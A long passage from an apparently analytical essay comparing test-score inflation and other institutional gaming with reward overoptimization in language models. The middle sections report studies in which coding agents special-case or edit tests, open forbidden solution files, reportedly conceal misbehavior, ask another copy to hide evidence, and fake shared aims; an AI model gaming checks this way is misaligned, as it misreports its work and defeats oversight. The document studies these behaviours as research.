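When the new test arrived, scores fell by about half a school year, then rose again, mostly between the first and second years. By 1990 the district's scores seemed to have fully recovered, but its pupils now scored about four months lower on the old test than pupils had in 1986.

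Some of the initial drop came from the scale, because the new test compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. On a similarly recent scale, the 1990 result on the old test falls to 3.7, the same as the 1987 result on the new test, which was then unfamiliar. The two scales don't match exactly, but by this comparison pupils' performance on an unfamiliar math test hardly changed in three years, while the published score rose by six months.

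To check whether pupils had made less effort on the test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave other pupils a second version of the new test, with different questions and no consequences. Those pupils' scores were within one school month of their official results. So neither low effort nor memorized answers can explain much of the gap, unless extra practice happened to hide their effects. Teachers had probably concentrated on the new test's topics and style of question.

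Reading scores followed a different pattern. The median fell from 3.8 to 3.0 when the new test was introduced, and by 1990 it had recovered by only one month. Gaming doesn't develop at a fixed rate, even in the same schools under the same rules.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the idea that high stakes inflate scores. It objects that the supporting evidence is thin and that this study used an unidentified district and unidentified tests. The complaint about secrecy is fair, since nobody else can check the district's figures, but the researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political risk. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because of that fear. In Koretz's later work in Kentucky, gains on the rewarded test far exceeded gains on another test, which also suggests that high stakes inflate scores.

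Math gaming in this district therefore seems to have grown within about two years and then slowed. In Kenya, too, the gap between the two exams appeared only in the second year of prizes. It is harder to tell whether the inflation had leveled off, because the district's data cover only the first four years of the new test and the researchers gave the old test only once.

Gaming can also keep growing for longer in some industries. Reynaert and Sallee document "startling increases" in the gaming of carbon emission ratings for cars in the European Union, which widened the gap between rated and real emissions. Buyers usually still benefit in their simulations because carmakers pass on part of what they save, but the climate presumably does not benefit.

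### Two training runs from 2026

Raychev and colleagues, who trained models to write stories, recorded ratings every ten steps. In one run, a writer and a reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters. The gold rating peaked at step 320:

| Step | Rating by the training judge | Gold rating |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1808 | 803 |
| 460 | 1972 | 502 |

These are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The training judge would therefore prefer the later stories about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would prefer the earlier ones about 85% of the time. Each judge has its own scale, so the difference between the two rating changes is not meaningful.

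The decline is probably real, but its size isn't reliable. At step 450 the gold rating was still 577, so about a quarter of the fall came in the last ten steps. Picking the highest of many noisy ratings also tends to select one inflated by chance, which exaggerates any later fall. Each setting had only one run. Across eight settings, writers lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end when the judge reasoned first, and 60 when it gave only a verdict.

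An early gain in true reward is not guaranteed. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for correct answers. Over 476 steps, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer) stayed near zero throughout.

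The average true reward stayed nearly flat while the model stopped answering most questions in the required format, because right and wrong answers fell together. Before training, the model answered 90% of the questions in that format, 50% right and 40% wrong, so its average true reward was 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. Afterward it answered 10.9%, with 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.03. Plain accuracy, which counts a missing answer as a failure, fell early in the run. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it dropped from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45.

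So the same run gives a flat line or a steep decline, depending on how we score silence. Neither is a hump.

The cause may be a length limit. The model could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of words) and had to put its answer at the end. Training rewarded longer text than would fit, so responses grew from 136 tokens to about 250, and the limit often cut off the final line. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't separate this effect from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. They ran the training only once.

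*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions another run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In the checklist run, the gold score peaked around step 240. The step at which quality starts to fall therefore varies widely and can be near the beginning.

### Why time is not incentive strength

In most training runs, developers fix the reward and the judge at the start, and only the model changes. Some developers retrain the judge partway through, which makes the run more like an institution. As training continues, the model usually moves farther from the reference policy, but not at a fixed rate. In the legal run, K grew nearly eightfold between steps 15 and 45.

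Almost everything in an institution can change. Teachers learn what a test covers and copy colleagues whose classes did well. Some leave, and their replacements have to learn the tricks or bring new ones. The pupils change every year. The authorities also revise the measure, sometimes because they have noticed the gaming.

The hypothetical workplace where a unit of gaming destroys twice what a unit of honest effort creates shows why time can't stand in for b. Suppose that honest effort responds to pay at once, but that people take a year to learn how to game:

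| b | Score at first | Score after a year | Outcome at first | Outcome after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

At every level of pay, the score rises over the year while the outcome falls, even though b never changes. Doubling b from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise the outcome after a year from 0.19 to 0.25, so an employer paying 0.25 who saw the outcome fall and decided that the incentive was too strong would be mistaken. If workers also got better at the honest part of the job with practice, the outcome could improve over time, even at the b that gives the worst result here.

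Model training has the same two dimensions. Developers can train for more steps, or they can loosen the setting that holds the model near its reference policy, which is closer to raising b. Raychev and colleagues varied that setting fiftyfold with a verdict-only judge. The loosest setting gave the highest peak gold rating, 1122, compared with 357 for the tightest. Loosening the setting helped in those runs, while training for more steps hurt in the run with the reasoning judge. The different judges may explain part of that contrast, but a developer can't infer the effect of loosening the setting from the effect of adding steps, or the reverse.

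### What an institutional series would need

To compare an institution's record with a training curve, researchers would need the rewarded score and an unrewarded measure of the outcome at many dates, starting before the reward was introduced. The content of both measures would have to stay the same, as would the reward once introduced. They would also have to follow the same people, or at least record who joined and left, and compare them with a similar group that faced no reward. Otherwise, a new curriculum or a change in the local population could look like gaming.

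The unrewarded measure is the hardest part to add later. A developer who saves the model from step 320 can have it write new stories for a new judge years afterward, but nobody can go back and give the third graders of 1987 another test. Koretz and colleagues had scores on the district's own test for each of five years, but results on the old test for only the first and last years. The first result, from 1986, was not a clean baseline because the old test still counted that year, and teachers had presumably learned to prepare pupils for it.

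## Coding agents that special-case tests

Suppose a developer wants a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and writes three tests for it: 0 should give 32, 37 should give 98.6, and 100 should give 212. A function that uses the conversion formula would pass. A programmer could also special-case the tests by writing a function that returns the expected answers for those three inputs and 0 for everything else. That function would pass too, but it would convert 20 degrees to 0 instead of 68.

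Coding agents are language models that edit files and run programs with little supervision. An agent that special-cases tests is much like a teacher who gives pupils the answers to an exam. The marks go up, but the pupils can't answer other questions. A new exam would expose the problem, and testing code on new cases takes almost no effort, so this kind of gaming is fairly easy to measure.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *SpecBench*. They asked OpenAI's agent Codex to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Codex worked out the correct output for each test program in advance and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the tests that Codex could see and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of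 the hidden ones. The search program managing the run chose the table because that version had the highest score on the visible tests.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. This measure also counts failures where the agent wasn't trying to game the tests. One agent wrote a database program that handled each command correctly on its own but not in combination, and the program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare.

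Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 2 for some input, for example, the changed test might expect 3. They instructed agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules.

The benchmark has 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter programming puzzles, each in two versions. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. When one expected answer was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the project tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles. On those project tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the test, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited it.

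The instructions also told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but the set-up kept returning failed work for another attempt. When the researchers let agents end the task by asking for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on project tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the cheating by OpenAI's models seems to have come from having no acceptable way to give up, which is also the situation of an employee who has an impossible quota and nobody to report it to.

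Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used 89 tasks that can be solved honestly. They left the reference solution and the grading tests in a forbidden folder that the agent could open, and recorded whether the agent opened it. They also ran four current models on two other benchmarks, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench but at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the benchmark, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is right to warn against pooling rates from different benchmarks.

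### Instructions and difficulty

Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative. Roth and colleagues gave five models increasingly specific instructions. The table shows how often each model opened the files.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
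| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The vaguest warning roughly halved the rate for every model except Gemini. Gemini's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%, but this could be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points. The figures for runs without an instruction are the hardest to interpret, because an agent might assume the folder is ordinary project material. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

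Wording had an even larger effect on the ImpossibleBench puzzles with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. Those loosest instructions contributed to the cheating by asking for code that passed all the tests, but the rate was still above 85% without that request.

In the workplace model, such instructions would increase workers' reluctance to game (t) and leave incentive strength (b) unchanged. Varying the stated stakes of passing the tests would be closer to changing b, but none of these experiments did that.

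In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave thirteen models a standard and a hard version of tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. Both versions had the same shortcuts, but the hard one required more honest work. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 commands, compared with 12 in the standard version. The average exploit rate across the models doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%. Every model's rate rose; o3's went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2%.

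The smallest of these rates are doubtful. Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for one model on one family of tasks. A rate that low would take at least 220 observations, but the paper describes only 10 instances per family with six steps each, or 60 steps in total. The overall increase is more believable than any single small rate.

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with agents cheating more on tasks that were easier in their original form. The two results are compatible if agents respond to how hard cheating is compared with honest work. Thaman made honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. In ImpossibleBench, honest work cannot succeed, and an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat.

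Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. Step five is the first that agents can't check for themselves, which probably explains the jump. A chain with its first hidden check at step three might produce a different curve.

Among Zhao and colleagues' programs, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and the gap includes failures that did not come from special-casing the tests. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

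### Cheating over the course of training

These benchmarks test finished models, whereas *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracks cheating during training. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. Training rewarded it for passing the test. The researchers separately checked the arithmetic, which gave them an exact measure of the true outcome with almost no effort.

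Of eight models trained this way, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the arithmetic, even though the reward was just as easy to game. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, 1.2% of which were cheats. When they resumed training against the test, some models began to cheat within 100 steps. Cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero for Llama 3.1-8B.

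Correct answers became rarer as cheating spread, so the models that cheated were overoptimized in the full sense. The same reward improved most of the untouched models, so the decline depended on what a model had already learned as well as on the flawed score.

In another experiment, the researchers used 2,000 example solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models generally began to cheat earlier when more of the examples were cheats. One small model's cheating rate leveled off at about 19% with 5% cheats and at roughly 50% with 10% or 20%. Another model reached about 80% at all three shares, so the effect of adding cheats again depended on the model.

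Reinforcement learning may make exploits more common in larger models. Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of runs by DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began from the same base model but had much more reinforcement learning. Thaman calls this strong evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive, which seems fairer because the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

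Models that learn to cheat in one setting can also misbehave in others. Zhao and colleagues cite a March 2025 OpenAI study, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior*, which found that models trained by reinforcement learning exploited test programs and carried the behavior over to other kinds of task. Thaman describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks later sabotaged work or pretended to share its trainers' aims during some evaluations.

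### From 11 hours to over 270

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its estimate depended on how it counted those attempts:

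| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. The longest tasks take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so 270 hours is far longer than any task METR tested.

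Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it may be unable to do. Counting it as failure can underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 copied the answers from a file, but did the work properly when that file was unavailable. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If METR missed any cheating, even the figure of 11.3 hours would be too high.

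Without a robust estimate, METR had to rely on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

### When gaming is deliberate

Calling gaming deliberate requires more evidence than a wide gap. Four signs would help:

- The agent can state what was wanted.
- It does something else that raises the score.
- It games less when detection becomes more likely.
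- It conceals what it did.

An agent should show at least the first two in the same episode, since otherwise it may have misunderstood the task. The case is much stronger if the agent also responds to detection or tries to conceal what it did, because a confused agent would have little reason to do either. Concealment isn't essential, though. Managers of job training centers, for example, chose their closing dates deliberately, but the rules allowed this.

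New York's exam graders fit the description fairly well, because they knowingly raised scores that were just below the cutoff. They did this much less after newspapers exposed the practice, although the end of regrading also made scores harder to raise. The Chinese factory workers are harder to classify. They presumably knew that the firm wanted units without defects, but someone who hurries may not notice a crooked label.

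There is good evidence that models sometimes know what was wanted and do something else. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, GLM-5.2 repeated an instruction not to read a folder's contents, then reasoned that running the files might still be allowed. Among Thaman's models with visible reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Such reasoning makes an accident unlikely, but an agent that considers a shortcut legitimate isn't knowingly disobeying. Training a model to express good values may not help much. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model trained this way still learned to cheat when coding tasks rewarded cheating.

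The evidence on detection is much thinner. None of these benchmarks varied the chance of being caught while keeping the instructions the same.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol concealing misbehavior, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence. But Claude Opus 5 volunteered that it had read the tests. In an ImpossibleBench run, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that broke the specification and justified it as necessary for older programs, and an AI monitor accepted the justification. Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model invented this justification or misunderstood the task.

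A skeptic could object that training can produce all four signs without any intent. Suppose training rewards accurate task descriptions, code that passes tests and summaries that users like, and penalizes cheating that a monitor catches. The model might then learn, as separate habits, to describe the goal correctly, special-case the tests, behave better when a prompt mentions a monitor and leave the shortcut out of its summary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a process that keeps high-scoring outputs can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing that weakness.

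The models' cheating in Khalifa and colleagues' results looks partly habitual. Qwen2.5-7B had seen examples of cheating, and it tampered with the test almost every time it cheated. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no such examples, always changed the target number instead.

But rewards shape people's habits too. A salesperson who learned to delay deals because it paid well is still delaying them deliberately. A behavior is deliberate if its parts work together as a plan, including in situations the agent hasn't met before, however the agent acquired it.

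Researchers could test whether an agent is gaming deliberately by telling it about an unfamiliar kind of check and varying whether that check could catch a particular shortcut. If the agent has merely learned to behave well when a prompt mentions checks, it should cheat less whether or not the check could catch the shortcut. If it is gaming deliberately, it should cheat less mainly when the check could catch it. An agent that adjusted its cheating to what the check could catch across many unfamiliar tasks would count as acting on a plan, whether or not it was conscious or deserved blame. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained on shortcuts can learn to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task, and this experiment could help show whether they do.

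Until someone runs such experiments, "gaming" is the safer word for most special-casing. The most likely exceptions are the attempts, reported by OpenAI, to hide evidence.

If agents cheat because they misunderstand the task, a lower cheating rate after clearer instructions is an improvement. But if they cheat deliberately, some of the decline may come from better concealment. METR therefore says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less visible misbehavior.

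## Measuring pressure on a common scale

None of the coding experiments changed what an agent stood to gain by passing the tests. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested something similar on 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several people's calendars. In half of the runs, the prompt said the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. In the simplest set-up, the model completed 54 of the 60 tasks with a neutral prompt and 52 with the bonus prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Su acknowledges that nobody can pay a language model, and three of the four kinds of task left almost no room for improvement.

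A promise in a prompt is therefore a poor counterpart to a piece rate. The reward used in training is a better counterpart, but to compare it with pay, we need a way to convert money into d, the distance from the reference policy.

Su tries to avoid units with "incentive elasticity", the percentage change in an agent's return on investment for each 1% change in an incentive. But a percentage change from zero is undefined, so elasticity can't describe the rise in b from zero that brought the clearest loss of quality in the Chinese factories. Elasticity can also vary along a curve. Su's simulation gave an elasticity of −0.30 for increases in thinking time and −0.60 for reductions. The elasticity for a bonus was 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero, but that number reflects the rule Su wrote for how simulated agents respond to pay.

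### A piece rate as the inverse of a KL penalty

A developer who uses a KL penalty trains a model to maximize its average score minus λK, where λ is the size of the penalty. Dividing by λ doesn't change which behavior is best, so the model might as well maximize

b × (average score) − K, with b = 1/λ

A worker paid a piece rate of b per point of score faces the same problem if K measures how unpleasant it is to depart from old habits. A weak penalty therefore corresponds to a high piece rate.

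The best response multiplies the old probability of each action by e^(b·score), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p_new = p_old · e^(b·score) / Z

If b is 1 and one action scores a point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. Solving the formula for b·score and substituting the result into the objective shows that no distribution does better than p_new. For any distribution p, the objective equals ln Z minus the KL divergence of p from p_new, and that divergence is zero when p is p_new and positive otherwise.

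Suppose the score is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. Its density is proportional to e^(−s²/2σ²). Multiplying by e^(bs) and completing the square gives e^(−(s − bσ²)²/2σ²), apart from a constant. This is the same bell curve with its center moved from 0 to bσ², so the average gain in score is bσ². The logarithm of the new density divided by the old one is bs − b²σ²/2, and s now averages bσ². Therefore:

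- K = b²σ² − b²σ²/2 = b²σ²/2
- d = bσ/√2

Moving the average of a normal distribution by m, while keeping its standard deviation σ fixed, incurs a KL penalty of m²/2σ². Baker's model also has a quadratic penalty, on effort. In both cases the response is proportional to the piece rate b, so doubling b doubles d, the square root of the KL divergence.

| Gain in score (SD) | K | d | Best-of-n with the same K |
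|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | About 3 draws |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | About 19 draws |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.12 | About 240 draws |
| 4 | 8 | 2.83 | About 8,100 draws |

No other change in behavior gains more for the same K, because the piece rate's gain of bσ² equals σ√(2K), the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues proved. They showed that the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This limit is lowest when t = √(2K)/σ, which is the piece rate b. Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling. With 1,000 draws, it raises a normally distributed score by 3.24 SD, while a piece rate with the same K would raise it by 3.44 SD.

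Economists have also used KL divergence to model workers. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) reviews theories in which an agent can choose any distribution of output at some cost. In Benjamin Hébert's model, that cost is proportional to the KL divergence from a default distribution. The best contract then resembles a call option, in which pay rises only after output passes a threshold. The bonus in the Chinese factories had a similar shape.

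In other theories in the review, K is not tied to effort. In a model by Diamond, the effort required depends only on average output. In another, by Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, workers can make their output more variable without extra effort. A worker who doubled the standard deviation of a normally distributed score without changing its average would have a K of 0.81, which is higher than the K for raising the average by one standard deviation, even though the worker put in no extra effort and got no better results.

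Under the KL formula, doing worse also takes effort. Lowering the average score by one SD takes as much effort as raising it by one SD, although most people find it easier to slack off than to work harder. Krähmer (2026), in *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, leaves such measures of effort out of his model partly because they don't always rise as results improve.

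The piece-rate formula depends only on the score, so it predicts that outcomes with the same score stay in the same proportions to one another. *An analytically solvable principal-agent model* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2023) makes a similar assumption, that merging equally paid outcomes doesn't affect the cost of effort. Researchers could test the prediction in the factories, where an hour that produced 90 units should have contained as many defects on average with the bonus as without it. Under the formula, the bonus could have made defects more common only if fast hours already had more of them. If hours with the same output had more defects under the bonus, workers changed how they worked in a way that the formula rules out.

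If d is proportional to b, the best-of-n equation becomes a parabola in b:

R = (ασ/√2)b − (βσ²/2)b²

The curve for the hypothetical workplace was also a parabola, b − b², but only because reluctance to game was uniformly distributed among its workers. The resemblance is a coincidence that results from assumptions chosen for convenience. The reinforcement-learning equation would give a different curve, with a b log b term.

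The conversion itself does not produce a downturn either. If the true outcome and the score are jointly normal, the true gain is also proportional to d. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites the 2022 reward-model study for this proportionality, but the proportionality fits only the early part of that study's curves.

To convert actual pay, a researcher would have to know the cost in money to each worker of moving one nat away from old habits. Suppose two clerks earn $20 for each point of score, and this cost is $10 for one and $40 for the other. Then b is 2 for the first clerk and 0.5 for the second. If σ is 1, their scores rise by 2 points and 0.5 points, and d is 1.41 and 0.35. The researcher could work out each clerk's cost per nat from how far the clerk moved, but would then need more levels of pay to test whether d is proportional to b.

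Many jobs have no unpaid behavior to use as a reference. The bean-sorting experiment in Malawi had five levels of pay, and a straight line fitted the output reasonably well. Extending that line to zero pay gives about 7 units a day, compared with the actual average of 7.35, but without pay people would presumably have stayed at home.

The conversion also fails for much of the model research. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning, so b was infinite throughout training, and the length of training limited how far the model moved. Equating a piece rate with an inverse penalty is therefore useful for deriving predictions, like the one about defects, but it is a poor way to place real pay on the d axis.

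### KL from an organization's records

A researcher could ignore money and calculate K from what people do. In an invented hospital, 5% of emergency patients leave in the last few minutes before a deadline that doesn't yet matter. After managers start to enforce it, 15% do, and all other departure times become less common in proportion. Then

K = 0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.95) ≈ 0.07

and d is about 0.26. Best-of-2 has a K of 0.19 and a d of 0.44. A threefold increase that would be obvious on any chart of waiting times thus counts as less movement than picking the better of two answers.

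That comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The hospital's K is for one patient, while a language model's is, by convention, for one answer to one prompt. If patients' departure times are independent, K adds up across patients, so a day with 100 patients has a K of 7.0. That is the same as best-of-n with about 3,000 draws, although the hospital has done nothing different. An organization's K could just as well be calculated per patient, per shift or per year.

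The hospital example also shows that d isn't always proportional to b. If each departure just before the deadline scores one point, the piece-rate formula produces the shift from 5% to 15% at b = 1.21. Doubling b raises the share to 37% and more than doubles d, to 0.70. But d can't exceed 1.73, because K is ln 20, or 3.0, when every patient leaves just before the deadline.

K also depends on what the hospital records. Suppose doctors used to admit half of the patients who left just before the deadline, and now admit 80% of them. Adding admissions to the calculation raises K from 0.070 to 0.099. More detail can raise K or leave it the same, but can't lower it, so a K calculated from an organization's data is only a minimum. Most changes in behavior, such as a doctor's shorter conversation with a patient or a packer's looser grip on a label, never enter a database. A higher K at one organization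 may just mean that it keeps better records.

A single new behavior can make K infinite. If no clerk altered a record before a target existed and some do afterward, the formula divides by zero. A researcher could assume that alterations had been possible but very rare, but K then depends on the assumed rate. If clerks now alter 20% of records, K is 0.88 if the old rate was one in a thousand and 2.26 if it was one in a million. K stays finite when clerks drop an old behavior, so Krähmer's statement that divergence costs are infinite whenever a distribution leaves out some outcome doesn't hold for this formula.

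Even with complete records, the researcher needs the distribution that would have occurred without the incentive. Records from before the incentive may work if nothing else has changed. For waiting times, the researcher could also use the smooth curve fitted to measure bunching, though it describes only the waits.

### Two optimizers and one model

Language models avoid most of these problems, because researchers can calculate the probability of every word under the reference policy. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold rating and to lower it.

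Best-of-n picks among answers the reference policy already gives, so K grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning updates the model at each step from the previous step's version, and without a penalty, K grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes also increase K without affecting either the proxy rating or the gold rating, as might happen if a model learned to write "however" instead of "but". But a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while K stays low.

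KL worked well enough to give smooth curves for a single optimization method. A hospital that kept the same kind of records could use KL to check whether its waiting times were moving farther from their old pattern each year. But if KL can't compare two ways of optimizing one model against the same score, it probably can't compare a model with a hospital either.

### True gain against score gain

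Another option is to leave pressure off the axes and plot the gain in the true outcome (vertical) against the gain in the measured score (horizontal), both in baseline standard deviations. Each level of pressure gives one point. Overoptimization appears where the true outcome falls while the measured score keeps rising.

If the score and the outcome are jointly normal and optimization only selects among existing cases, luck in the score produces a straight line whose slope is their baseline correlation. In the earlier example, where the variance of luck was half that of the outcome, the correlation is 0.82, so a gain of 2 SD in the score comes with a gain of 1.63 SD in the outcome. If the path bends below this line, selection for luck can't be the whole explanation.

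Gao and colleagues interpret their equations similarly. They attribute the shortfall in the initial slope (α) to regressional error, and most of the later bend (β) to answers unlike the reward model's training data.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold rating against the proxy rating, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than they had against KL. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy rating to achieve the same gold rating, and it later reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy ratings to predict preferences accurately, so the horizontal axis would need another adjustment before adding data from schools.

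The second-year results from Kenya would be at 0.14 on the horizontal axis and −0.02 on the vertical axis. India would be at 0.22 and 0.15, if we treat unrewarded subjects as the true outcome. Houston math would be at 0.024 and 0.003 for each ten-point increase in a teacher's share of pupils. These points come from different exams and different kinds of bonus, so they do not form a single curve.

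All three gains are also close to zero. Best-of-2 sampling raises a normally distributed score by 0.56 SD on average, more than twice the largest of these gains. The school results therefore provide no evidence about what happens at the much larger gains that researchers produce with language models.

However, the distance from the origin depends on whose standard deviation we use. Pupils' marks differ for many reasons that a teacher can't change. Suppose that differences in teaching alone had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the pupils' scale, an invented figure. India's gain of 0.22 would then be 1.1 SD on the teachers' scale, between best-of-4 and best-of-5. Researchers would also have to choose a scale for language models, using either the variation among answers to one prompt or the variation across all prompts.

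In Houston, the two exams had a correlation of 0.63. If the bonus had raised marks in line with that correlation, a gain of 0.024 SD on the rewarded exam would have come with a gain of about 0.015 SD on the other, five times the estimated gain. The shortfall may be a sign of gaming, but it is well within the margin of error. A correlation among pupils may also be the wrong benchmark for the effects of a change in teaching.

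Natural units are better than standard deviations when the score and the outcome can both be measured in them. For the flat-wage factory workers, the gain in non-defective items was about 94% or 76% of the gain in output, depending on how defects were distributed among items. These figures don't count any damage from defective items.

This plot is the most useful of the candidates for comparing organizations with language models. It shows whether the outcome falls while the score rises, which doesn't depend on how anyone measures pressure, as long as the score keeps rising as pressure increases. The plot therefore works even if K is infinite or the price per nat is unknown. Choking would also be easy to recognize, because the path would turn back to the left when the score itself fell.

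An employer can't use the plot to decide how much to pay, since two firms may reach the same point with very different bonuses. The plot also has no published equation to test yet. If the proxy rating were exactly proportional to d, the best-of-n parabola would carry over to this plot, with a different scale on the horizontal axis, but the proportionality was only rough. A firm with good data on five or six levels of pay could therefore compare its path with the language models' only by eye.

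## Audits, changing metrics and human judgment compared with reward ensembles and penalties

Even without a common scale for the pressure in a bonus scheme and in a training run, a firm can compare what stops the gaming in each. If workers and language models go wrong for the same reason, a remedy aimed at that reason should help both. Reducing the pressure would help under almost any explanation, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. A remedy that removes only the effect of luck, or that works only on someone who expects to be caught, is more informative because it would help under fewer explanations.

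### Auditors with something to lose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years.

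Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles. Independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors therefore probably skipped measurements.

The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for the new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and sent engineers unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year they also paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

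Across all pollutants, the estimates from Duflo and colleagues imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 84.5% | 55.7% |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The improvement in true compliance was only borderline significant, but a survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, cut their emissions the most. The measured score therefore got worse while the true outcome improved, which is the reverse of overoptimization.

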